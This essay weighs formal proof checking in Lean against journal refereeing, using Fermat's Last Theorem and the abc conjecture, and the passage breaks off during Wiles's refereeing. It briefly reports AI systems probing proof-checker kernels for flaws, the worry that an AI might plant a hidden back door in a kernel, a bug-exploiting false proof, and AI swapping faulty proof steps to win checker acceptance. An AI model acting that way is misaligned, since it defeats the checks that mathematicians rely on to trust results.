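# Are formally verified proofs more reliable than refereed proofs? Fermat's Last Theorem and the abc conjecture as test cases

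## The two theorems and the two ways of checking a proof

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a theorem, step by step, from things mathematicians already accept. In research mathematics, journals usually have the steps checked by refereeing. A journal sends the paper to one or more experts, they read it, and an editor decides whether to publish it. A refereed proof is one written for human readers that a journal has accepted in this way. A formal proof is one written in a formal language, in which a computer program has checked every inference. The software for writing and checking formal proofs is called a proof assistant. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light are among the best known.

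Fermat's Last Theorem has both a refereed proof and a formal one. Andrew Wiles's proof went through refereeing in the 1990s, with an error and a repair along the way, and on 4 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof in Lean. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the formal proof runs to 13 million lines, which AI generated in 11 days. A journal published Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture in 2021, but most number theorists do not accept it, and nobody has released a formal proof.

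### Fermat's Last Theorem

Some squares are the sum of two other squares, such as 3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2 and 5^2 + 12^2 = 13^2. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that this never happens with cubes, fourth powers or any higher powers. Mazur, in *questions about numbers*, states in one line that when n is greater than 2, two nth powers never add up to an nth power. The theorem covers only positive whole numbers, since 0^n + 1^n = 1^n would otherwise be a counterexample for every n.

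Pierre de Fermat wrote the claim in the margin of a book in the 1630s. *Introduction to Fermat's Last Theorem* (1994) translates it as "it is impossible to separate a cube into two cubes", and likewise for every higher power. Fermat added that he had a marvellous proof, but nobody has ever found it.

### The abc conjecture

Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser proposed the abc conjecture in the 1980s. It concerns the equation a + b = c, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers with no common factor. Surprisingly, adding two numbers seems to restrict which primes can divide the result.

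The restriction involves the radical of a number, which is the product of its different prime factors, each used once. For example, 72 = 2^3 · 3^2 has radical 2 · 3 = 6. For a triple a, b, c, the restriction uses the radical of the product abc, which is usually bigger than c. For 3 + 4 = 7, the product is 84 and its radical is 42. For 1 + 8 = 9, however, the product is 72, and its radical, 6, is less than 9.

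Triples like this are rare. Waldschmidt (2015), in *Lecture on the abc conjecture and some of its consequences*, counts 120 among roughly 15 million triples with c below 10,000. But there are infinitely many. The triple 1 + 80 = 81 has radical 30, and repeatedly squaring 81 gives another such triple each time, because the number one less than each new square is divisible by a higher power of 2.

To measure how extreme a triple is, mathematicians use its quality, log c / log rad(abc). This is the power to which one must raise the radical to get c. For 1 + 8 = 9 it is about 1.23. The record in Waldschmidt's lecture belongs to a triple that Eric Reyssat found:

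2 + 3^10 · 109 = 23^5, that is, 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343.

The only primes involved are 2, 3, 23 and 109, so the radical is 15,042, much smaller than c, which is more than six million. The quality is about 1.63.

The conjecture is that, for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples have c > rad(abc)^(1+ε). In terms of quality, this means that only finitely many triples lie above any given cut-off greater than 1, even 1.001. Equivalently, for every ε > 0 there is a number K such that c < K · rad(abc)^(1+ε) for all triples. The conjecture gives no value for K.

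### From abc to Fermat

A strong enough form of abc would prove nearly all of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Suppose x^n + y^n = z^n, with any common factor already divided out. Then x^n, y^n and z^n are an abc triple with c = z^n. Raising numbers to a power brings in no new primes, so the radical of the product x^n · y^n · z^n is just the radical of xyz. That is at most xyz, which is less than z^3, since x and y are both smaller than z. Now assume the explicit bound c < rad(abc)^2. It follows that

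z^n < (z^3)^2 = z^6,

and n is at most 5. Mathematicians had dealt with the exponents 3, 4 and 5 by the 1820s, so that would finish the theorem. Reyssat's triple, at 1.63, is well inside the bound, but Waldschmidt notes that nobody knows whether every triple is.

The ordinary conjecture gives a weaker result. *Understanding Fermat's Last Theorem's Proofs* (2025) runs the same argument with ε = 1/2 and arrives at z^(n−4.5) ≤ K. Because z is at least 2, this rules out every n above a threshold that depends on K. If K were 1 or 2, the whole theorem would follow at once, but K is unknown, so the number of exponents left to check is also unknown. Mathematicians have proved only much weaker statements than either form of the conjecture. The best general bound in Waldschmidt's survey, by Stewart and Yu in 2001, still allows c to grow roughly exponentially in the cube root of the radical.

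So "a proof of abc" could prove any of several statements, only some of which would settle Fermat's theorem. Anyone checking such a proof has to find out which statement it proves.

### What a referee does

The fullest account of how journals check proofs is *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024), which draws on 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors, and on 100 technical reports by referees. At the most prestigious journals, an editor first asks senior mathematicians for a quick opinion on whether the result is important. If their opinions are favorable, the paper goes to a technical referee, who checks whether it is right. Journals usually use only one technical referee because the work is so heavy. The interviewees put the average time at eight to ten hours, and one remembered spending about six weeks on nothing else.

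Most referees look for the outline of the argument rather than reading a paper line by line. They skip the steps they could do themselves and spend their time on the places where they can't see how the argument could work. An expert often knows in advance where those are. One interviewee would open a 70-page paper on a famous question at page 37, since "this is where the action has to be". Referees also slow down when something looks suspicious, such as a result that seems too strong for the methods, a lemma that doesn't fit with what they know of the area, or a passage where the writing suddenly gets careless. The rest may get very little attention. One referee read the first part of a 34-page paper closely, thought it excellent, and simply believed the second part.

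Refereeing depends a good deal on trust. Referees normally know who wrote the paper, and they check the work of authors with a solid record less closely, at least in the areas where those authors earned it. They also mostly accept cited results without checking them. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) describe this as a form of knowledge by testimony, since mathematicians sometimes use published theorems without checking the proofs. Relying on published results can lead to errors. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees watched a doctoral student present a result that could not be true. The student's own computations were correct, but they relied on a published paper that contained a mistake.

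The referee then writes a report to the editor. Some referees certify that everything is correct. Others are more guarded, and a few admit that they did not check every detail but are comfortable with the overall structure. Referees rarely report a fatal mistake. Far more often they get stuck and report a gap, meaning a step that the written argument does not justify, whether or not anyone can repair it. Usually the author fills the gap with a more careful explanation, but sometimes the author withdraws the paper. Occasionally they reach a stalemate, in which the referee still has doubts after the author's explanations but can't point to a definite error.

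Readers can therefore infer from a paper's acceptance that at least one competent person was convinced, mostly about the steps where that person expected trouble. This check is very valuable because experts are good at guessing where arguments fail. It protects less well against a mistake in a step that looked routine to both author and referee.

### What a proof assistant does

Hales defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The number of steps is so large that in practice a computer has to do it. Lean is the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, and one of the smallest theorems in The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* is enough to show the parts:

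```lean
example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
```

The statement is between the colon and the `:=`. The `rfl` after it is an instruction for building the proof, short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. Lean turns this instruction into a proof term, which is the whole proof written as a single expression in Lean's logic. The kernel, the part of the program that decides whether to accept a proof, then works out what the term proves and compares that with the statement.

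To check that 1 + 1 = 2, Lean only has to unfold definitions. It builds the whole numbers from 0 and a "next number" operation S, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Addition is defined by two rules: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). So 1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = S(S(0)). Both sides are now the same expression, so Lean accepts the proof. If the right side were 3, the two sides would differ by one S and Lean would reject the proof. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem went through the same procedure on a far larger scale.

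In this design, it matters little who or what wrote the instructions. An accidental bug in a proof-building routine will probably produce an invalid term, which the kernel rejects. Users have to trust the kernel, which is much smaller and so easier to get right, although kernels have had faults too.

The kernel checks inferences but takes the axioms, the statements a proof assumes without proving, as given. Lean has three standard axioms. Roughly, they allow a proof to treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, to pick an element from any nonempty collection, and to treat objects linked by a given relation as a single object. These are mild assumptions by the standards of ordinary mathematics. Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that standard set theory translates into the kind of logic Lean uses, and that a version of that logic translates back if one adds some assumptions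 about very large infinite sets. Asher (2026) reports in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* that the formal proof uses only the standard axioms.

But a user can declare further axioms, and the kernel will then accept whatever follows from them. An author can also write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will treat the unproved statement as an assumption. The editor will even show tick marks beside a theorem that depends on a lemma containing `sorry`, as long as the theorem's own proof is complete. A user can detect this by asking Lean to list the axioms the theorem depends on.

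The abc conjecture is a current example. Hunt (2026), in *Levent Alpöge*, reported on 8 December that Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced several results obtained with the company's AI model Claude, including a generalization of abc to larger number systems. The release consists of 41 Lean files that contain statements, with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, where the proofs should be. The files specify the exact wording of Alpöge's claims but do not yet prove any of them.

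A new proof in Lean doesn't have to start from scratch. It can cite anything in Mathlib, the main community library, which by Hales's count has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Referees similarly trust earlier results in the literature, but the kernel has checked a proof of every theorem cited from Mathlib. It can't check whether a definition captures the idea mathematicians had in mind, so people have to read the definitions.

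A proof is harder to check when its author may be trying to fool the checker. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category, along with deliberate fraud. For such cases it recommends comparator, a tool that starts from a statement written by someone trustworthy. Comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, rechecks it with the kernel, and confirms that it proves exactly the trusted statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives mathematicians similar advice, saying that Lean code carries an important signal but that code written by AI has to pass some tests first.

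### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who call a checked proof reliable may mean that the theorem is true. This meaning has the least to do with the proof itself, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees found a serious mistake in a paper of his that the journal *Inventiones* had accepted, and withdrew the paper at the last moment. Someone else proved the result two years later.

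Mathematicians who call a proof reliable may mean that every step follows as written, or only that an expert could repair any gaps. Wiles's first version of the Fermat proof was not correct as written, but it turned out to be repairable.

They may also mean that the proof establishes the theorem its author announced. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes this from whether the proof is valid. Suppose that a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem required n to be at least 3 and, by mistake, also less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the statement would be trivially true. A kernel would correctly accept a short proof of it, but that proof would not establish Fermat's Last Theorem. The blog Mathematics and Computation warned in 2013, years before AI wrote any of these proofs, that running a proof checker is only part of what it takes to trust formalized mathematics.

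Some mathematicians, such as O'Neil (2012) in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, would also require an author to convince other mathematicians before an argument counts as a proof. By that standard, Mochizuki's manuscript would not have been a proof in 2012 even if everything in it was right. The requirement is reasonable, but it concerns understanding, and an argument that nobody can follow may still be correct.

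Reliability here means the chance that a proof is correct, given that it passed the check. A proof is correct if its steps as written prove the statement as written. Showing that that statement is also the announced theorem requires separate evidence.

Defined this way, reliability depends on what people submit as well as on how good the check is. In an invented example, 90 of 100 papers are correct, and a referee passes all of those and half of the 10 wrong ones. Then 90 of the 95 accepted papers are correct, about 95 percent. If only 50 of the 100 had been correct, the same referee would have passed 75, and a third of those would be wrong. With a checker that passes only one in a million wrong proofs, the reliability of accepted proofs would barely change. A kernel therefore has a large advantage when more doubtful proofs are submitted, provided its failures stay that rare when a person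 or program is searching for them.

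## Three positions on which kind of checking deserves more trust

Mathematicians argued about formal checking decades before any computer could check a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Some think formal proofs are more reliable because a kernel, unlike a referee, checks every step. Others think theorems are reliable because people understand them and keep working with them. Those in between think the two kinds of checking catch different mistakes and neither deserves more trust. The camps overlap, and the philosopher Jeremy Avigad has written in support of more than one.

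### The case for formal checking

A proof fails if any one of its steps fails, so long proofs are hard for a fallible reader to check. In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2020) considers a reader who has a 1 percent chance of misjudging each step of a formal derivation. The chance of judging all 100 steps of a derivation correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. For 200 steps it is below 14 percent, and for 400 it is below 2 percent.

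To be 99 percent sure of 100 steps, the reader can misjudge no more than about one step in 10,000. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Even if each line were a single step, the reader could misjudge no more than about one step in 1.3 billion for the same confidence.

Referees read much shorter texts, but they get through them partly by skipping steps and trusting authors. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist who turned to proof assistants after learning of mistakes in his own published work, thought respected authors were a particular danger. He said experts hardly ever check a hard technical argument in detail if they trust the author and the argument resembles others they know to be right.

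Referees could not certify every part of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Hales wrote in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) that "carefully implemented proof checkers make fewer errors than mathematicians", with a joking exception for Jean-Pierre Serre. One of his examples of an error is Josip Plemelj's 1908 solution to a problem about differential equations from David Hilbert's list, which mathematicians accepted until Andrei Bolibruch refuted it in 1989.

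A kernel applies the same rules to the last step of a proof as to the first. In *Formally Verified Mathematics*, Avigad and Harrison (2014) argue that mathematics is unusually well suited to formal verification because its language is precise and its rules of argument are clear. People can therefore write proofs as derivations from axioms and check them with software, which makes the claims more reliable.

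Under this argument, readers place most of their trust in the kernel instead of the author and referee. Its defenders consider this an improvement because a kernel is small enough to study. Hales notes that the underlying logic could still be inconsistent, the code could contain a mistake, a devious user could find a way around the rules, or the compiler, operating system or hardware could fail.

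People have reduced some of these risks by proving theorems about the checkers. John Harrison, for instance, used the proof assistant HOL Light to verify HOL Light itself. One of Gödel's theorems implies that HOL Light cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so Harrison wrote two proofs. One verified a weaker HOL Light, without the axiom that infinite collections exist. The other used a HOL Light with a stronger axiom of infinity to verify the standard version. Mark Adams then imported the verification into a separate program called HOL Zero. Hales expected that, as more systems checked each other in this way, one of them could contain an error only if all the major ones were failing together.

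Lean now has something similar. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a kernel called con-leche, which the AI model Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. Nobody can check a referee in a comparable way, but de Moura, who created Lean, still calls con-leche "not bulletproof" because the software that turns its code into a running program may have bugs.

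Referees would still have work to do. N. G. de Bruijn, who designed one of the earliest proof-checking systems, wrote in 1991 that referees of computer-checked papers "need not bother about correctness" and could consider whether the work was interesting and new. Bernstein quotes the remark with approval in *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (2025) and adds that authors who check a proof by computer before submitting it also find mistakes before they waste anyone else's time.

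In his October 2026 post about Lean, Hales writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". He also writes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, at roughly 500,000 lines, took about 20 years of human labor, while the one for Fermat's Last Theorem took AI 11 days.

But the post also raises a concern. According to Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026) ("What is Terence Tao 'afraid' of?"), Hales points out that AI has already scanned Lean's kernel for flaws, and asks how anyone could prove that the AI left no hidden defect or back door. This is a serious problem for the argument. A small kernel deserves trust because people can inspect it, and they lose some of that assurance if they leave the inspection to the same kind of system whose proofs the kernel has to check.

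Hales had already accepted in 2013 that no check is perfect, partly because cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory. He estimated the effect on a large calculation about E8, an important symmetry group, which used 64 gigabytes of memory for 77 hours. At a typical rate of 1,000 errors per billion hours for each megabit, the expected number of errors is

(1,000 / 1,000,000,000) × 512,000 megabits × 77 hours ≈ 39.

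People had repeated the calculation about five times and always got the same answer, so the errors evidently did no lasting damage. A computer can easily repeat a check, whereas a second careful reading by a referee may take weeks. Formal checking can therefore deserve more trust without being certain, as long as its remaining risks are smaller than the risk that a good referee overlooks something.

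### The case for expert scrutiny

The best-known reply is by the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, who argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust theorems through a social process, of which publication is only an early stage. Other mathematicians read the proof, put it in their own words and look for a simpler one. They generalize the theorem, use it in their own work and connect it with results from other areas. All this tests the theorem many times beyond the referee's check, because if it is false, somebody is likely to run into trouble, perhaps by finding that it implies something they know to be wrong.

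In this account, formal logic plays very little part. Mathematicians believe that a formal derivation of an accepted theorem exists, but De Millo and colleagues said, in a passage Bernstein quotes, that "for almost all theorems no such deduction ever took place or ever will". The second half of that claim now looks doubtful. Hales mentions a project, launched in September 2026, that aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code. But the first half was true in 1979, and mathematics was working well enough.

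Just as small chances of error at each step accumulate and make a long proof look hopeless, small chances of catching an error accumulate each time people use a theorem. Suppose, for illustration, that each use of a false theorem has a 5 percent chance of exposing it. The theorem would have a 90 percent chance of surviving two uses, but only about an 8 percent chance of surviving 50 (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08). This assumes that each user might notice something the others missed.

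De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were mainly attacking the formal verification of computer programs. They thought such proofs were so long and dull that nobody would read, simplify or teach them, so the social process would never start. Their argument also applies to 13 million lines of Lean. People will continue to study and use Fermat's Last Theorem, but they will mostly study Wiles's argument, so their work will test the formal text only indirectly.

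The geometer and Fields medallist William Thurston gave a related argument in a 1994 essay on proof and progress. He thought people were usually not very good at checking whether a proof is formally correct, but quite good at detecting where it might be weak. He attributed the reliability of mathematics to careful and critical thought about ideas. Thurston had programmed computers himself, and he acknowledged that getting a program to run at all takes a far higher standard of correctness than mathematicians demand of a proof, but he argued that mathematics had become reliable without that standard.

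Understanding can catch errors that no check of the steps would reveal. An expert often knows roughly what the answer should be, and can test a claim on a familiar example before reading any of the proof. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees knew that the doctoral student's result could not be true, although the student's own computations were correct. A kernel checks the steps without comparing the theorem to any such expectation.

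Some recent philosophers put more weight on understanding. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check without understanding anything, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp and use. People once needed the ideas before they could write an enormously complicated logical proof, but AI can now produce formal proofs that correspond to no argument a person understands. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Proof* (2026) goes further, arguing that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value, meaning whatever makes it serve mathematicians' purposes.

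These are good reasons to want more than a formal proof, but they don't show that experts are better at telling correct proofs from incorrect ones. De Toffoli and Duede themselves say that a Lean formalization "secures certainty". They also recall that Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained in 1993 about one of Thurston's own theorems. The theorem contained a major insight, but Jaffe and Quinn thought its incomplete proofs could create a roadblock for other mathematicians. Someone could accept everything these philosophers say about understanding and still trust a kernel more.

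In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a different doubt about what a reader learns from a successful check. Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By a skeptic's standard, Friedman does not know that OpenAI's recent results are true before studying them personally. That seems right, but it applies equally to a refereed theorem that one cites without reading the proof. The objection favors reading proofs for oneself, which very few people can do for Fermat's Last Theorem.

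The social process also fails sometimes, even when people build on a result. Hales gives an example from topology. In 1937 Waraskiewicz published a theorem that every connected shape in the plane that looks the same at every point is a simple closed curve, like a circle. Gustave Choquet generalized it in 1944. Generalizing a theorem is supposed to be one of the best tests of it, but Choquet didn't notice that this one was false. R. H. Bing found a counterexample in 1948, so a mathematician working on the subject did eventually catch the mistake.

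### The case that the two checks catch different mistakes

Avigad's 2020 paper supplies much of the theory for the middle view, although it starts from a strong claim about formal proof. Avigad defends what philosophers call the standard view, that a mathematical statement is a theorem if and only if its formal version has a formal derivation. On this view, an ordinary proof is a high-level sketch of such a derivation. If a reader questions a step, the author should be able to justify it in increasing detail until they reach steps that everyone accepts. Mathematicians seldom need to go that far unless something has gone wrong.

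Referees and other readers plainly judge many proofs correctly, even though by Avigad's own arithmetic they should almost never be right about a long one, and a sketch gives them even less to check. Avigad concludes that they must have ways of making their judgments robust. For example, they can split an argument into parts that are easier to check separately, or compare different approaches to the same result. A mistake in one place is then more likely to show up elsewhere.

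The philosopher Yehuda Rav rejected the standard view because of the same puzzle. Mathematicians usually write that one thing follows from another without explaining why, and Rav thought that readers supply the reason from their understanding of the subject, which nobody can fully capture in a formal system. Avigad agrees that a proof conveys more than a list of inferences, but he argues that "understanding" is too vague to explain what makes a proof correct. He adds that without the standard view, we couldn't explain why people so regularly succeed when they try to formalize mathematics. He concludes that formal derivations set the standard of correctness and that mathematicians have informal ways of meeting it.

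If this is right, the two kinds of checking should tend to miss different errors. An expert uses knowledge of the subject to compensate for steps that nobody examined closely, and can miss a false one when nothing else looks odd. A kernel checks every step, but it can't detect when a definition fails to express the intended idea.

Bernstein cites a case that fits this pattern. Sébastien Gouëzel and Vladimir Shchur reported in 2019 that an attempt to check a proof by computer had revealed a gap in a published proof in geometry. They repaired the gap and certified the result with the proof assistant Isabelle, so the main theorem was true despite the flaw in its published proof.

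Using both checks helps most when their failures are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that expert readers miss one wrong proof in 10 and a formal check misses one in 100. If the misses are independent, only one wrong proof in 1,000 will get past both. But the second check adds little if the same misunderstanding causes both misses.

People can easily overestimate how independent two checks are. Hales retells Richard Feynman's story about two teams of physicists who spent two years on a calculation and agreed on the answer. An experiment then gave a different value. The discrepancy came from an arithmetic error, and the teams' calculations turned out to be less independent than everyone had believed.

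Lawrence Paulson, the computer scientist who created Isabelle, acknowledges failures in both formal verification and refereeing. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that Isabelle, like many other proof assistants, has had soundness bugs, and that for all he knows someone will find a monstrous new one tomorrow. In an earlier post on broken proofs, from January 2026, he discusses corrections listed in Thomas Jech's book *The Axiom of Choice*. The problems Jech notes include a published construction that does not work, a result that its author announced and later withdrew, and an error that one mathematician found in another's paper.

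Paulson remarks that people have used this list as evidence of both the strength and the weakness of the mathematical community. Both readings make sense, since mathematicians found and corrected the errors, but a surprising number had accumulated in one specialized area. The list can't show which is right because it contains only the errors that somebody caught. Lists of soundness bugs have the same limitation, since a long one could mean that the software is bad or that people have searched it thoroughly.

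The middle view also has a weakness, because two checks can fail in different ways and one can still fail much less often. To avoid ranking them, its defenders have to show that the checks fail at similar rates or protect against problems too different to compare. That looks difficult when the question is only whether the steps as written prove the statement as written, since this is exactly what a kernel checks. The view is more convincing when the question is whether to believe the theorem an author has announced.

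### Four points of disagreement

People who disagree about the two methods often disagree about how frequently and how badly refereed proofs fail. Hales quotes Ralph Boas, a former executive editor of *Math Reviews*, as saying that proofs are wrong "half the time". Boas hadn't measured this, and his remark doesn't distinguish a missing detail from a false theorem. Hales says that incorrect proofs of correct statements are too common to catalogue. A believer in formal checking will see thousands of bad proofs that referees let through. Someone who trusts experts can answer that the statements were correct anyway, and that a repairable gap does little harm.

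It is also unclear how often checkers accept falsehoods. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. An independent checker, nanoda, also accepted it. Paulson knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. But de Moura (2026) notes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof needed a different bug in each program and that the version of nanoda that accepted it was outdated. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge checkers by the many years in which people used them honestly or by the few months in which AI has been able to hunt for their flaws.

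The checked statement may also differ from the intended one. Granville (2023) asks on what basis anyone should place more confidence in formal proofs, and points to the role of the people who enter a proof into the machine. AI now does much of that work, and the result may not match the paper it accompanies. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, by Xena's count.

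Even when the formal statement is correct, a formal proof of it may not show that the paper's proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish finding some formal proof of a theorem from faithfully translating a particular written proof. An AI model required to produce code that Lean accepts may replace a faulty step with a different argument that works. The theorem would then have a valid formal proof, but the written proof would still be wrong. This matters much more to someone who wants to learn from the paper than to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

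The last disagreement is over whether these famous cases generalize to ordinary papers. Experts have studied Wiles's proof for three decades, which is the kind of attention De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had in mind, and an AI company later ran a very large project to formalize the theorem. Mochizuki's proof is unusual because it was published but widely rejected. An ordinary paper gets perhaps a day of a referee's time and may have only a few careful readers afterwards. Many people who trust the social process would expect it to work less well on such papers, while those who trust formal checking think it would help these papers most.

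## The 1993 error in Wiles's proof and its repair

The error in Wiles's proof is one of the best-documented cases of a referee catching a serious mistake. Wiles announced the proof in June 1993, and a referee's question that summer exposed a gap. In May 1995 the *Annals of Mathematics* published a corrected proof that replaced the faulty step with a different argument. Supporters of formal checking and of expert scrutiny can both cite the case in their favor.

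### Earlier failed proofs

Mathematicians already had good reason to distrust proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. Some earlier mistakes were minor. Leonhard Euler's 1753 proof for cubes, for instance, had an error that others could fix. But in 1847 Gabriel Lamé and Augustin Cauchy each believed they had proved the whole theorem, and both were wrong. According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015), they had tacitly assumed that certain complex numbers factor into primes in only one way, as whole numbers do. This fails, for example, among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers:

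6 = 2 · 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

None of these four factors breaks down further. Ernst Kummer exposed the false assumption and invented objects called ideals to restore a kind of unique factorization. Ideals became a basic part of modern algebra, but nobody managed to prove Fermat's theorem for every exponent with them. A proof assistant would have required Lamé and Cauchy to state and prove their assumption.

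The Wolfskehl prize, a German prize of 100,000 marks, attracted many more attempts from 1908. Anthropic counts 621 incorrect proofs in the first year. A referee who mistakenly passed only one in 100 of them would have accepted about six.

Experts made serious attempts too. In 1988, TIME's *Solving The Puzzle* reported that Yoichi Miyaoka of Tokyo Metropolitan University, who had sketched a proof at the Max Planck Institute in Bonn, "seems to have broken the code". By 17 April the *New York Times* had the headline "Fermat's Last Theorem Still Has 0 Solutions", according to *The Saga of Andrew Wiles 1988-1995*. When Wiles announced his own proof, the Caltech mathematician Tom Apostol told the *Los Angeles Times* that people had found errors in earlier claims and that it was hard to say whether Wiles's proof was correct until it had been checked and published.

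### How Wiles's proof works

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a^n + b^n = c^n for some nonzero whole numbers, where n is a prime of at least 5. (Earlier proofs cover the exponents 3 and 4, and every other exponent is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime.) In 1985 Gerhard Frey proposed studying the curve

y^2 = x(x + a^n)(x − b^n).

This is an elliptic curve, which here means a curve where y^2 equals a cubic in x with three different roots. The same construction works for squares, where solutions do exist. The solution 3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2 gives y^2 = x(x + 9)(x − 16), which Rubin and Silverberg use as an example of a modular elliptic curve in *A Report on Wiles' Cambridge Lectures*.

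The definition of "modular" involves counting solutions. If we use only remainders after division by 11, this equation has 15 solutions. By convention we add a "point at infinity", which makes 16, and subtracting this from 11 + 1 gives −4. Every other prime gives a number in the same way. A curve is modular if, for all but finitely many primes, these numbers match the coefficients of a suitable modular form, which is a highly symmetric function. The form for this curve is an infinite series that begins q − q^2 − q^3 − q^4 + q^5 + q^6, and its coefficient of q^11 is also −4.

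Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura conjectured that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. Gerhard Frey argued that a curve built from a counterexample to Fermat's theorem would be too strange to be modular, and Jean-Pierre Serre turned this into a precise conjecture. In the summer of 1986, Ken Ribet proved enough of Serre's conjecture to show that Fermat's theorem would follow from Taniyama and Shimura's.

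Ribet's argument uses the level of a modular form, a whole number related to the primes at which the corresponding curve degenerates. For Frey's curve, these are the primes that divide abc. Points on an elliptic curve can be added together, so a point can be multiplied by n. Because a^n, b^n and c^n are nth powers, the points on Frey's curve that give zero when multiplied by n behave as if the curve degenerated only at 2. Ribet proved that if the curve were modular, there would have to be a modular form of level 2 matching those points. No form of the required kind has that level, so Frey's curve can't be modular.

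Wiles set out to prove that Frey's curve must be modular. He didn't need to prove the whole Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, because Frey's curve is semistable, meaning it degenerates only mildly at any prime. Ribet had shown that the curve could not be modular, so a proof that all semistable elliptic curves are modular would show that the counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem could not exist.

For a semistable curve, Wiles usually started with the points that give zero when multiplied by 3. The symmetries of the algebraic numbers permute these points, and this action is called a Galois representation. A theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell shows that, apart from some exceptional cases, this representation comes from a modular form. Wiles then had to extend the result to 9, 27 and all higher powers of 3.

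He did this by comparing two rings, which are systems of objects that one can add and multiply. One ring, R, describes all extensions of the representation that satisfy certain conditions. The other, T, describes only the extensions that come from modular forms. If the two rings are the same, every permitted extension is modular, including the elliptic curve's. In May 1993, Wiles found a way to handle the exceptional cases using the prime 5 and a second elliptic curve that he already knew to be modular.

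### The step that failed

In 1991 Wiles found a numerical test for whether R and T are the same. It uses the size of a finite group called a Selmer group, whose elements correspond to small variations of the representation. This group is always at least as large as a certain number computed from T. Wiles had to prove that it is no larger.

Wiles hoped to bound the Selmer group with an Euler system, a tool that Victor Kolyvagin had developed for this purpose. An Euler system is a large collection of algebraic objects, called cohomology classes, attached to different finite sets of primes. Each class restricts what the Selmer group can contain, and the classes must be compatible so that one can combine the restrictions. Matthias Flach had constructed the classes for sets containing a single prime. Wiles learned of this in August 1991, dropped his earlier approach and tried to extend Flach's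 construction to larger sets.

Rubin and Silverberg explain that Flach's classes bound the exponent of the Selmer group but not its order. The order is the number of elements, while the exponent is the smallest positive number that gives zero when it multiplies every element. Suppose Wiles needed to show that the group had at most 9 elements. A result like Flach's would show only that 9 times any element is zero, which is also true of some groups with 9 × 9 = 81 elements. To rule out these larger groups, Wiles needed classes for sets of two or more primes, and by the fall of 1992 he believed he had them.

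Wiles had not constructed the Euler system correctly. Faltings (1995), in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles*, reports that its higher levels "could not be constructed". The bound Wiles claimed on the size of the group turned out to be true, but in 1993 he had no valid proof of it, and his proof of Fermat's theorem depended on it.

### How a referee found the gap

Nick Katz, a colleague of Wiles at Princeton, had already seen the argument. In NOVA's *The Proof* (1997), Katz recalls that Wiles told him about the project in January 1993. To check the argument without attracting attention, Wiles presented it that spring in a graduate course called "Calculations on Elliptic Curves". The students didn't know what the course was for, and after a few weeks the only listener left was Katz, who didn't notice the mistake.

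Wiles then gave three lectures at the Newton Institute in Cambridge from 21 to 23 June. Many leading people in the field attended, and Ian Stewart said in a 1995 lecture, *Fermat's Final Fling*, that experts widely acclaimed the proof. The story was on the front page of the *New York Times* the next day. But Wiles could only sketch an argument of this length in three lectures, and he did not make the manuscript public.

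Wiles submitted the manuscript, about 200 pages long, to the journal *Inventiones Mathematicae*, whose editor divided it among six reviewers. One of them, Katz, went through his part with the French mathematician Luc Illusie, and says he did nothing else in July and August. Once or twice a day, Katz emailed Wiles to say that a line seemed wrong or that he didn't understand it, and Wiles would explain.

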